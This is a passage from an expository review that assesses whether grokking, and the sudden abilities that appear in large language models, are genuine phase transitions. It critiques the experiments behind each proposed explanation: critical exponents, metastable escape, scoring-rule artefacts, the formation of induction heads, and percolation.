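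Kalra and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to 99% training accuracy, varying the learning rate and the initial weight variance. Networks that reached the edge of stability tended to have higher test accuracy. But both settings can affect test accuracy in other ways, so this correlation does not show that reaching the edge improved it.

Sharpness is also an unreliable guide to generalization. If a network multiplies its input by two weights, the weights 1 and 1 give the same predictions on any data as 4 and ¼. But when the network is fitted to a single example with input 1 and target 1, the first pair has a sharpness of 2 and the second about 16. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) questions whether sharpness should count as a measure of generalization at all, and cites evidence that the correlation between the two breaks down when Adam replaces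 stochastic gradient descent. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025), the flattest solution had a much lower expected error than the solution it was compared with in a toy classification problem with two training examples, but had no such advantage in a toy regression problem.

Tuci and colleagues argue that if training at the edge never settles at a point, what matters is the set of weights among which it keeps wandering. They measure the dimension of this set from the rates at which a training step stretches or shrinks displacements in every direction, not only the direction of largest curvature. Their measure builds on the older Lyapunov dimension. By that older definition, a process that stretches one direction by a factor of 1.1 per step and multiplies all the others by 0.8 has a dimension of about 1.4, however many weights there are. They prove that this kind of dimension,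 rather than the number of parameters, limits the worst gap between training and test error within the set.

This could explain how huge networks generalize while their training is unstable. But it is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that networks at the edge generalize better than stable ones. It also applies to training that runs long enough at fixed settings to settle into such a set. The language models that Cai and colleagues studied often left the edge when the learning rate fell near the end of training, so the final weights may come from a stable phase.

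## Is grokking a phase transition?

According to claim 4 of the criticality hypothesis, a network that suddenly gains an ability has crossed a boundary between phases. The most closely studied example of a sudden gain is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and generalizes abruptly much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on part of the table for an operation on two symbols, and tested it on the rest. In one run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it showed little sign of generalizing until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half.

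The delay depends on the amount of training data. When the network trained on 25–30% of a table of how permutations of five objects combine, removing one percentage point of training data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose nearly together.

Most later studies use modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. A clock works this way with p = 12, so 9 + 5 is 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on this task had placed the numbers around circles and added them by combining rotations. Measures of this mechanism improved gradually while test accuracy was still flat, and accuracy jumped only once the network had lost most of what it had memorized. So a sudden rise in accuracy need not mean a sudden change in the weights.

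### What would count as a transition

A physicist would first ask for a control parameter, and training time, the usual horizontal axis, is a doubtful choice. Water cooled below 0 °C can stay liquid for hours and then freeze all at once at a constant temperature. The control parameter is temperature, and the time of freezing does not show where the transition lies. Better candidates for grokking are settings an experimenter can hold fixed, such as the share of the table used for training, the noise in the updates or the strength of weight decay. The order parameter should describe the network's internal state, because accuracy can stay flat while that state changes.

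The change must also sharpen as the system grows. Changing a network's width or parameter count alters what it can learn, so for modular addition a better measure of system size may be the modulus p, which sets the size of the problem.

The last question is whether the transition is first-order or continuous. At a first-order transition the two phases coexist, so repeated runs at the same setting should split into two groups. There should also be hysteresis, meaning the change happens at one value when the control parameter rises and at another when it falls. At a continuous transition the runs form one group, whose fluctuations grow without limit as the system gets larger.

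### Evidence for a boundary

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this procedure to modular addition. They used one transformer design throughout and treated the modulus p as the system size, with primes from 53 to 251. The control parameter was the training fraction, and they trained 50 networks at each setting. The order parameter measured how concentrated the variation in the network's internal activity was in its five strongest directions.

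The order parameter rose more steeply for larger primes. Bi and colleagues calculated a Binder cumulant, a ratio of averages over the runs that should have the same value for every prime at a true phase transition. The curves for different primes crossed near a training fraction of 0.39. In a second experiment, with primes up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions, the estimated crossing was 0.42, and the spread of the estimates fell from 0.057 to 0.019. The run-to-run fluctuations also peaked higher for larger primes. A power law fitted these peaks much better than a curve that levels off. The two fits differed by 16.8 on a standard criterion for comparing models, where a difference of 10 counts as strong evidence.

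This is good evidence that the change sharpens with p, at least over this range. But Bi and colleagues compared the power law with only one kind of levelling-off curve, and the largest prime is less than eight times the smallest. A larger p also puts each number in more training equations. At a training fraction of 0.4, each number appears in about 42 when p is 53 and about 317 when p is 397, whereas adding spins to a magnet doesn't change how many neighbours each spin has.

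Training also stopped after at most 40,000 steps. If shrinking the training set increases the time to generalize as steeply as Power and colleagues found, some networks below the boundary might have generalized with more training, and the boundary would depend on the length of training. Repeating the experiment with ten times as many steps would test this.

### A jump or a continuous change?

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) derived a first-order transition for networks with one hidden layer. They added random noise to the updates and trained until the distribution of the weights stopped changing. The result is an equilibrium, as in a magnet, and does not depend on training time.

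In their first model, the target is a linear function of the input along one direction, plus a smaller cubic term along the same direction. The order parameter is a hidden unit's overlap with that direction. The control parameter is

u = n²σa² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, σ² the noise variance, d the number of inputs, N the width and σa² the scale of the output weights.

The theory assigns each hidden unit a penalty that depends on its overlap. When u is small, the penalty has a single minimum at zero overlap. As u grows, two more minima form near +1 and −1, and at u = 30.2 they become as deep as the one at zero. A unit's overlap can then jump from zero to about 1 without settling in between, so the transition is first-order.

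Rubin and colleagues' simulations started with 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. In them, u reaches 30.2 at a noise variance of 0.18, and the networks began to learn the cubic term at about that variance. The change became sharper as the researchers scaled up width, inputs and data together.

Just past the transition, some units have aligned with the target and others have not. Each unit that aligns reduces the network's error, so aligning another would reduce it by less, which keeps the two groups in balance. The network's output therefore changes gradually even though individual units change abruptly. For addition modulo 401 with 1,000 hidden units, the theory predicts that the two groups coexist as the noise variance falls from about 0.227 to 0.175, and that the error falls by 30% over that range.

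Of the accounts of grokking, this one comes closest to the standard set by the magnet, because the theory predicted where the transition would occur and simulations found it there. But the theory's main approximation replaces the training set with an average over all possible data, which removes the gap between training and test error. Rubin and colleagues report that this gap appears in simulations with finite data. The theory explains why a network starts to learn a feature, but not the long period of memorization.

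In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) treated almost the same kind of network as having a continuous transition. Their network also had one hidden layer with squared activations, and it learned addition modulo 97 from half of the addition table. They trained 30 copies, all of which reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182. In their analysis, training epoch corresponds to temperature, weight decay corresponds to an external field, and the sum of the squared weights is the order parameter.

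Chen and colleagues estimated critical exponents directly, by fitting power laws to averages and fluctuations across the runs, and also with the renormalization group, which normally merges neighbouring spins into blocks and tracks how the interactions change. Hidden units have no neighbours, so the researchers calculated how strongly each pair interacts through the loss and arranged the units along a line with strongly interacting ones close together. They then merged adjacent units in pairs and fitted the change in the average interactions between first and second neighbours. Two numbers from that fit determine all five exponents.

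| Exponent | What it describes | Direct fit | Renormalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Fluctuations of the loss | 0.549 | 0.556 |
| β | Size of the weights | 0.545 | 0.503 |
| γ | Fluctuations in the size of the weights | 0.480 | 0.438 |
| ν | Sharpening with p | 1.400 | 1.444 |
| δ | Response to weight decay | 2.001 | 1.870 |

The two sets of exponents agree within 1% to 10%, which is striking, but there are reasons for caution. Chen and colleagues placed the transition at epoch 145, where test accuracy rose fastest, but the fluctuations in weight size peaked at epoch 118, and at a critical point the two should coincide. They fitted α, β and γ over three different stretches of training, and within each stretch the distance from epoch 145 varied only about threefold. That is too little to distinguish a power law from many other curves. The units also fit only loosely on a line, because the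 closest ones interact only about twice as strongly as the most distant ones. The agreement would be more convincing if the same procedure gave different exponents for units in random order.

The strongest evidence is the size test, in which the spread of grokking times across runs narrowed as p increased over seven values. This is consistent with Bi and colleagues' claim that the change sharpens, although the test uses training time as the control parameter.

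The two theories differ on the type of transition. In the renormalization group, a first-order transition in one dimension gives a scaling exponent of 1. Chen and colleagues found 0.69 and 0.65, which imply a continuous transition. The data from Bi and colleagues are mixed. The Binder cumulant dips near the transition, and a dip that stays negative as the system grows suggests a first-order transition. Extrapolated to infinite p, the minimum was 0.00 ± 0.16 in the first experiment and −0.67 ± 0.11 in the second. But the runs at each setting formed a single group, not the two expected if phases coexisted, so Bi and colleagues left the question open.

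A hysteresis test on the network that Rubin and Chen both studied could help decide between their accounts. An experimenter would lower the noise slowly until the units align, then raise it and check whether they lose alignment at a higher noise level than the one at which they aligned. Chen and colleagues added no noise to their network, so the experiment would have to add it.

### Exponents from a solvable model

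Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, found a continuous transition in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model is a classifier with one adjustable threshold. Positive examples lie above a small value ε, negative ones lie below −ε, and gradient descent moves the threshold smoothly towards its final value.

Suppose the threshold starts at 1 and decays towards 0 as e^(−t), the smallest positive training example is 0.2, and ε is 0.01. Training error reaches zero when the threshold falls below 0.2, at t = 1.6. Test error reaches zero only when the threshold falls below 0.01, at t = 4.6. The delay occurs because a limited training sample rarely includes examples right at the edge of its class.

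Near the end, the test error falls in proportion to the remaining time, so its exponent is 1. If the examples fill a ball in D dimensions instead, the misclassified ones lie in a thin cap of the ball, and the exponent is (D + 1)/2. A more general formula also accounts for the density of examples near the edge.

Žunkovič and Ilievski tested this on a cellular automaton task. With most of the model held fixed, the fitted exponents in three examples were 0.85, 0.75 and 0.84. Their formula gives about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 from the measured dimensions and densities, a fair match for the first two. When they trained the whole model, the exponent was about 2.5 without regularization (a penalty on large weights) and 0.7 or 0.9 with it, depending on the type. In one case, where the model received only the exact state of the neighbouring cells, the error instead jumped by a quarter.

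These are exact results about when the error vanishes, but they do not describe a critical point like the magnet's, because no large collection of units becomes correlated. The exponent reflects the geometry of the data, and the threshold crosses ε at a definite moment even though there is only one parameter.

### Why does it take so long?

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the delay in grokking to the network getting stuck in a metastable state. They studied a linear network with three layers of weights, 170 parameters and two features to learn. The regularization penalizes large weights in every layer, which can give the loss two minima for each feature, separated by a barrier: one where the network ignores the feature and one where it has learned it.

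As the researchers slowly raised the regularization strength, the network lost one feature at 0.36 and the other at 0.42, close to the 0.35 and 0.41 that their formula gives. They then took a network that had lost one feature and lowered the strength to 0.32. It needed about 5,500 epochs to relearn the feature, compared with about 10 for a network that started from random weights. This is hysteresis, which is characteristic of a first-order transition.

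The escape depends on the noise from random batches, whose strength is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. By the Arrhenius law, the delay should grow exponentially with batch size over learning rate. If a barrier multiplies the delay by 10 at one batch size, it should multiply it by 100 at twice that size. Ersoy and Wiesner averaged 50 runs at each of five learning rates, and the logarithm of the delay fitted a straight line with an R² of 0.991. They kept the batch size at 64, so this experiment did not test the predicted effect of changing it.

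In another experiment, with only 25 training examples, test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell abruptly towards it. This resembles grokking, but the network started in the trap and never memorized its examples, because a linear network cannot. In ordinary grokking the network starts from random weights, which avoided the trap in Ersoy and Wiesner's main experiment.

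Their formula makes the two minima equally deep at a strength of about 0.295, so at 0.32 the trapped state should be the deeper one. The network escaped that state in the simulations, but the formula does not explain why the other state would be favoured.

Barriers created by regularization also cannot explain the most famous example of grokking, because Power and colleagues used no weight decay in that run, which took nearly a million steps.

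Rubin and colleagues' account suggests an entropy barrier, a bottleneck of rare weight settings between memorizing and generalizing. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) looked for this barrier and did not find one. The paper instead compares grokking to a glass, a liquid that cools too fast to crystallize and then creeps slowly towards equilibrium. A glass can take extremely long to settle without crossing any phase boundary.

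Bi and colleagues reply that slow relaxation alone does not naturally explain why curves for different primes cross at nearly the same training fraction. The argument is reasonable, but their limit on training steps weakens it, because slow relaxation stopped at a fixed time can also look like a boundary. Measuring the crossing at several training lengths would show whether it settles at one value or keeps drifting towards smaller fractions.

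In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) offer a simpler explanation. As the overall size of the weights grows, training loss typically falls and then stays low, while test loss falls and then rises again. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training examples at once but generalize only after its weights have shrunk. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, decay alone shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step, so halving them takes about 700 steps. This slow shrinking can delay generalization without a barrier or a phase transition.

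### Avalanches in the gradients

Two April 2026 papers by Wang connect grokking directly to criticality. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* and its companion, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, claim that training passes through a self-organized critical state.

The method assigns each weight's gradient to a point on an artificial random graph. Any gradient among the largest 10% passes 30% of its value to its neighbours, which may push some of them over the threshold too. The avalanche size is the number of times a gradient passes on its value in this way. Wang compared networks with different numbers of parameters N and fitted the size of the largest avalanche as N raised to a power D.

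For addition modulo 59, D fell from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after it, and stayed above 1 in networks that never generalized. D differed between the networks that grokked and those that didn't 100–200 epochs before accuracy did, so it could help predict grokking. For XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, D rose from 0.90 to 1.20. Wang interprets D = 1 as a critical state that attracts both systems.

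The value D = 1 has a much simpler explanation. A tenth of the weights start above the threshold whatever the network's size, so avalanches grow in proportion to N unless the gradients have some special structure. Wang's control with independent random gradients gave D ≈ 1. The two systems pass through this value in opposite directions, but neither stays there, so the crossings don't suggest an attractor either. In the modular-addition networks, D was already about 0.9 at the moment of grokking.

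The value of D also depends on how it is measured. In some runs the redistributed gradients were used in training, and leaving them out changed D by up to 0.14 for modular addition. That is more than the difference between D and 1 before or after grokking, which is only about 0.1. XOR cannot show delayed generalization, because it has only four examples and no separate test set. These papers show that the structure of the gradients changes when the network learns, which is a much weaker claim than self-organized criticality.

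### Which accounts conflict?

| Study | What varies | What counts as size | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | Noise or amount of data, at equilibrium | Width, inputs and data together | First-order |
| Žunkovič and Ilievski | Training time | None needed | Usually continuous |
| Bi and colleagues | Training fraction | p | Unresolved |
| Chen and colleagues | Training time and weight decay | p | Treated as continuous |
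| Ersoy and Wiesner | Regularization and learning rate | Not varied | First-order, with a delayed escape |
| Wang | Training time | Number of parameters | Self-organized critical |

Several of these accounts are compatible because they answer different questions. Rubin and colleagues describe which states a network prefers, and Ersoy and Wiesner describe how long it can remain in a less preferred one. A network could have a first-order transition in its equilibrium state and still grok late because it is trapped, much as supercooled water stays liquid below its freezing point. The account based on the solvable classifier could also be correct for that classifier's data and not apply to modular addition.

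Rubin and colleagues' jump conflicts directly with Chen and colleagues' critical exponents, since both concern one-hidden-layer networks with squared activations. Rubin and colleagues' first-order account has the stronger evidence so far, because its theory predicted where the change would occur. The glass account conflicts with any explanation that relies on a sharp boundary, and existing experiments have not trained networks for long enough to rule out the glass account.

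A first-order transition would justify describing grokking in terms of phases, but it would not support the criticality hypothesis because it has no critical point. Rubin and colleagues' networks gain a useful feature by changing phase, which is the general form of claim 4, but they gain nothing from being poised between the phases. Chen and colleagues make the most direct argument for a continuous transition, which criticality would require, but their argument depends on the assumptions behind their definitions of temperature and distance.

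### How far the results reach

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu and colleagues induced it on images, language and molecules, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. Everything called grokking therefore probably does not have one cause, and a theory of hidden units aligning probably cannot cover all of it. Liu and colleagues also removed grokking from arithmetic tasks, so models can learn these tasks without the delay.

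The experiments that look most like physics cover a narrow set of conditions. Bi and colleagues used one transformer design with a width of 128, and Chen and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer. In modular addition, one exact rule determines every answer, the data contain no errors, and a network can memorize the whole training set. Ordinary text and images contain many partial rules that a network can learn at different times. A sharp transition in a small arithmetic network shows that learning can be abrupt, but it gives little reason to expect a single transition in a large model trained on varied data.

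## Are sudden gains in large language models phase transitions?

Claim 4 also covers abilities that appear when developers build a larger model. Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to these in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes their description, in which performance is "near-random until a certain critical threshold of scale is reached" and then rises well above chance. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

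The overall loss of language models, by contrast, falls smoothly as they grow, following a power law that lets developers estimate a larger model's loss before they train it. Wei's examples suggested that abilities could appear at thresholds that the loss curve doesn't show, much as a liquid freezes at one temperature even though its molecules slow down steadily as it cools.

### What the scoring rule does

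In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that accuracy on whole answers jumps while the loss on individual tokens improves smoothly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If each token has the same independent chance of being right, the chance of a correct answer is the token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

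| Token accuracy | Ten-token answer entirely right | 100-token answer entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost never |
| 0.8 | 11% | almost never |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 points to the score, while going from 0.8 to 0.95, half as large an improvement, adds another 49.

The addition results fit this account fairly well. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The last step looks large partly because the third model has 13 times as many parameters as the second, with no model in between. Digit accuracy rose by about 64 points per tenfold increase in parameters over the first gap and 44 over the second, so the improvement wasn't speeding up. Carrying makes the digits depend on one another,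 so this calculation is only a rough check.

The ten-token curve also fails the size test used for the magnet. If we treat answer length as system size, a phase transition should sharpen around a fixed error rate per token as answers get longer. But a 100-token answer reaches the same score as a ten-token answer only at a tenth of the error rate, so the threshold moves towards perfect per-token accuracy as length increases. The curve keeps the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of the error rate.

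Schaeffer's reply shows how a smooth improvement can look like a jump, but not why token accuracy improves at a particular scale. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a direct test that fits the smooth curve to models below the jump, uses it to predict the size at which the score will rise, and compares that with the observed size. If the two sizes match, many emergent abilities would be predictable after all.

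Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, cites sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. Every curve is smooth in a finite system, so the shape of one curve can't show whether a sudden gain is a phase transition.

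### Is model size a control parameter?

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, object to the physics comparison itself. They doubt that language models have clear phases. They also note that temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" on the horizontal axis stands for many interdependent weights, a huge body of human text, or both. A jump in accuracy might mean only that training has finished assembling something. Nobody would say that a computer program undergoes a phase transition when adding its last line takes it from failing completely to working.

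The objection about temperature is weaker than it looks, because developers can fix the training recipe and vary only the number of parameters, and physicists also ignore much detail when they describe a magnet by its temperature. The demand for internal evidence is a stronger objection. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence means that a system has reorganized so that a simpler description predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics does for water without tracking molecules. Such a reorganization can happen gradually, and a sudden jump in a score doesn't show that it has happened. *Emergence*, a review by the physicist McKenzie (2025), similarly defines an emergent property as one that the parts lack, and notes that nobody has established whether discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for it.

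Finite-size scaling needs a control parameter and a system size that can vary separately, as temperature and the number of spins do in a magnet. When a plot's horizontal axis is model size, the same quantity has to serve as both.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives a definition that avoids this. It requires a sequence of models, a stated distribution of questions, a scoring function and a separate condition that the experimenter varies. Each finite model gives a smooth curve of score against that condition, and the ability is a candidate for emergence only if the curves approach one that changes sharply at a particular value of the condition. Zhao considers even this sharp limit insufficient evidence of a new mechanism. Wei's plots give one point per model, but this definition needs a whole curve for each.

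Zhao adds two simpler explanations to rule out. A benchmark may mix easy and hard questions, so that the total score stays flat while performance falls on the easy ones and rises on the hard ones. Larger models may also make better use of the worked examples in a prompt, in which case many abilities that seem separate would share one cause.

### Jumps within one training run

A model of fixed size can also change abruptly during training. The best-studied case is the formation of induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An attention layer contains several units called heads, each of which draws information from particular parts of the earlier text. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a text contains A B C and later A B, the head makes the model more likely to predict C next.

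The usual circuit has two parts. A "previous-token" head in one layer marks every position with the token that came just before it. In a later layer, the induction head attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token there. In the example, the first C is marked with B, so at the second B the induction head attends to that C and copies it.

Barez and colleagues report that these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training in Olsson's models. In the same window, the models abruptly got better at using earlier text, which Olsson's team measured by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th. This measure has no all-or-nothing threshold, so the scoring-rule argument doesn't apply. The overall loss curve had only a small bump. When Olsson's team built the previous-token step directly into the attention calculation,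 one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never acquire and deeper models gained it earlier, which is good evidence that the circuit produces the ability.

It is much weaker evidence for a phase transition. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings predict when the heads form:

tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × (batch size)^0.63 × (context size)^0.38

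Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens needed for induction heads to form by about 55%, but lowers the number of updates by about 23%. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Late formation of induction heads in small models therefore can't explain abilities that only large models have.

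Aoyama and colleagues also found something closer to a phase boundary. With a context of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. In experiments with artificial text, whether the heads formed depended on how often pairs of words recurred and how reliably the first word predicted the second. An experimenter can hold both quantities fixed throughout training, so a proper test would be to see whether the boundary between conditions where heads form and conditions where they don't sharpens in larger models.

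A sudden gain in an ability doesn't necessarily mean that any of the heads behind it changed suddenly. According to Barez and colleagues, Aaditya Singh's team found in controlled experiments that many heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour, and that their mostly additive contributions produced the sharp change in ability.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a phase transition in a model with 3.6 million parameters. They trained it from five random starting points to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. The loss was smooth, but around epochs 230 to 250 several statistics of the generated text changed together. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply.

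Hong and Hong argue that their measures avoid the scoring-rule problem because they are continuous. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, which is the same all-or-nothing scoring as in the ten-token example, with fewer tokens.

Hong and Hong's main order parameter has a similar weakness. They count the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and divide the variance of the count by its mean. A ratio of 1 indicates randomness, and a lower ratio indicates regularity. During training, the ratio for correct words fell from about 1 to below 1, while the ratio for misspelled words rose towards 1. But if each word is correct with an independent probability f, the ratio is 1 − f for correct words and f for misspelled ones, so both trends follow from the model getting more words right, without any new order in the text. This doesn't explain the sharp cusps they also saw, but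 with only one model size, they couldn't test whether the cusps sharpen as models grow.

### Mechanisms that could produce a threshold

Percolation theory describes when scattered pieces join into one connected whole. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), by Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, applies it to transformers trained on a formal language, meaning artificial text with known rules. In Zhao's summary, the regularities a model has learned are points in a network, and links join the ones that can combine. A general ability appears when a large connected cluster forms.

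A simplified version shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose each concept can combine with four others on average, chosen at random, and the model has learned a fraction f of all concepts. Each learned concept then has 4f learned partners on average. Following the links out from one concept is a branching process with parameter 4f, so clusters stay small until f passes 25%, where the parameter passes 1. When f is 27.5%, about 18% of the learned concepts belong to one giant cluster. The share is 58% when f is 37.5%, and 80% when f is 50%. At these three points, the cluster holds about 5%, 22% and 40% of all concepts, learned or not. Suppose also that a question needs two concepts picked at random from the whole language, and that the model can answer only when both are in the cluster. It can then answer about 0.2%, 5% and 16% of questions, although f has less than doubled.

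This is a real continuous transition, and an experimenter can test the model's predictions on artificial text, where the concepts are known and the links can be controlled. Doubling the number of partners per concept should halve the threshold, to 12.5%. A language with more concepts should give a sharper rise at the same fraction. Nobody knows what to count as a concept in a language model trained on the internet, so the theory can't yet predict where a threshold would lie.

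Eric Michaud and colleagues' 2023 "quantization model" explains how individual abilities can appear suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly. In this model, a network learns many separate skills, starting with those most often useful. Assume that how often each skill is needed is proportional to one over the square of its rank, and that the loss is the total frequency of the skills not yet learned. Then 5.8% of the original loss remains after 10 skills, 0.6% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000, which is close to a power law. Learning the 101st skill lowers the remaining loss by only about 1%, but performance on a benchmark that tests exactly that skill goes from failure to success.

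The steps in this model are abrupt but don't involve criticality, because the network learns each skill independently and no correlations spread through the system. The theory does predict the order in which the network learns the skills, if someone can measure how often the training data require each one.

A solvable model of in-context learning, which Zhao also describes, comes closer to a phase transition in the physical sense. It uses a simplified attention layer without the softmax function, and its prompts contain examples of linear regression problems. The theory takes the limit in which the input dimension, the prompt length and the number of different training tasks all grow together. The network memorizes the training tasks when there are few per input dimension, and learns a method that works on new tasks when there are many. The number of tasks per dimension is therefore a control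 parameter separate from the size of the system. It is still unknown whether the same boundary exists in full transformers.

### Do abilities change their relationship at a critical size?

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) looked for a transition in the relationship between two abilities. The loss of the eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, follows a single power law to within about 0.8%. Amin compared the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The truthfulness score fell as the reasoning score rose in small models, but both rose together in large models from several families. Amin measures coupling as the change in the truthfulness score divided by the change in the reasoning score from one model size to the next, and defines the critical size as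 the size where this ratio crosses zero.

The evidence for a critical size in Pythia is inconsistent. The paper's abstract gives a correlation of −0.989 between the two abilities below the critical size, but its introduction gives the same figure for all eight models. If the correlation covers all eight, the relationship is unlikely to reverse within the family. The estimated critical size is 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends beyond the largest model. Only two models are larger than 3.5 billion. Elsewhere the paper places the 1-billion-parameter model at the transition, although that size is below the interval.

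A change of sign is also different from a phase transition. Amin acknowledges that researchers already knew truthfulness scores can fall and then rise as models grow. The slope of any such U-shaped curve changes sign at the bottom, however gentle the curve. Amin writes that the change "is not gradual", but in the paper's formula the coupling rises in proportion to the logarithm of model size, and nothing in the formula becomes sharper in a larger system.

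Some of the supporting evidence is circular or weak. Amin calibrated the predicted boundary on scores from OLMo, a model family from another laboratory, but presents OLMo's zero coupling at that boundary as independent confirmation. Amin also divides both scores by the width of the model, which turns their negative correlation positive in five families. If width grows tenfold while one score rises from 30 to 80 and the other falls from 30 to 25, the divided scores fall from 30 to 8 and from 30 to 2.5. They fall together only because the denominator grew. Amin acknowledges that dividing by width can create a false correlation.

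The critical size varies between families from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, and the five Qwen3 models show no change of sign. Amin attributes this to better training data. That is plausible, but a theory that allows the threshold to move this far, or disappear, needs a way to predict its position from the training data. The paper does show that improving one ability can worsen another in small models, and that the loss curve doesn't reveal this.

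*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) makes a related claim about internal representations. During legal reasoning, they occupied 45% fewer dimensions in models with 70 billion parameters than in models with 8 billion, while mathematical reasoning showed no such change. The paper compares this drop to symmetry breaking, which also occurs when a magnet cools and acquires a direction. Comparing only two sizes can't show whether the change between them was abrupt.

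### Has anyone predicted a threshold in advance?

A theory of criticality would be most useful if it could predict a threshold before anyone crossed it. In percolation this is possible in principle. Below the threshold, the average size of the cluster around a randomly chosen concept is 1/(1 − m), where m is the branching parameter. This size is 2 at m = 0.5 and 5 at m = 0.8. Its reciprocal falls linearly, from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to zero at m = 1, so an experimenter could extrapolate to the threshold while every cluster was still small.

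Nobody appears to have made such a forecast for a language model. Zhao lists forecasting a threshold from small-scale measurements as an open problem. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for early warnings comes from researchers who first saw a transition, then went back through saved checkpoints for signs of it.

The best forecasts so far rely on an earlier change inside the network rather than on criticality. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting points. The models gained the induction ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the previous-token head formed. Howe turned this gap into a forecasting rule and tested it, unchanged, on new set-ups. The rule predicted the ability's arrival to within 150 steps in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10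 with a different artificial language.

The fixed gap failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which made the gap 2.3 times as long. A proportional rule worked better. It predicts that the ability will appear at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning sign appears, and it passed a further blind test in 5 of 5 runs. Howe also built a language in which the previous-token head is useful for another reason. In that language, the head gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where the induction ability could not develop. Combining this warning sign with an early change in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms.

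Howe's method works because one part of the circuit normally has to exist before the whole does. It needs no control parameter or critical exponent, but someone must know the parts in advance. Measures closer to physics have done less well. Howe describes work by Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer, who used a quantity modelled on heat capacity to find early signs of four kinds of transition, but didn't report how much warning it gave or how often it raised false alarms. Howe's own spectral measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning during grokking, but failed on new runs.

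This matters because developers want to know before training ends whether a model will gain a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a weapon. Barez and colleagues warn that if a small increase in size or training time can add an ability, tests on smaller models and earlier checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model.

The right precaution depends on the cause of the jump. If the scoring rule causes it, evaluators can measure success on each step of a harmful task. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes a ten-step task only 11% of the time, so a test of the whole task would greatly understate its ability. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. If the model learns skills one by one, evaluators need to know how often the dangerous one comes up in the training data. At a continuous phase transition, growing correlations could give a warning,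 but at a first-order transition there may be none, as when supercooled water suddenly freezes.

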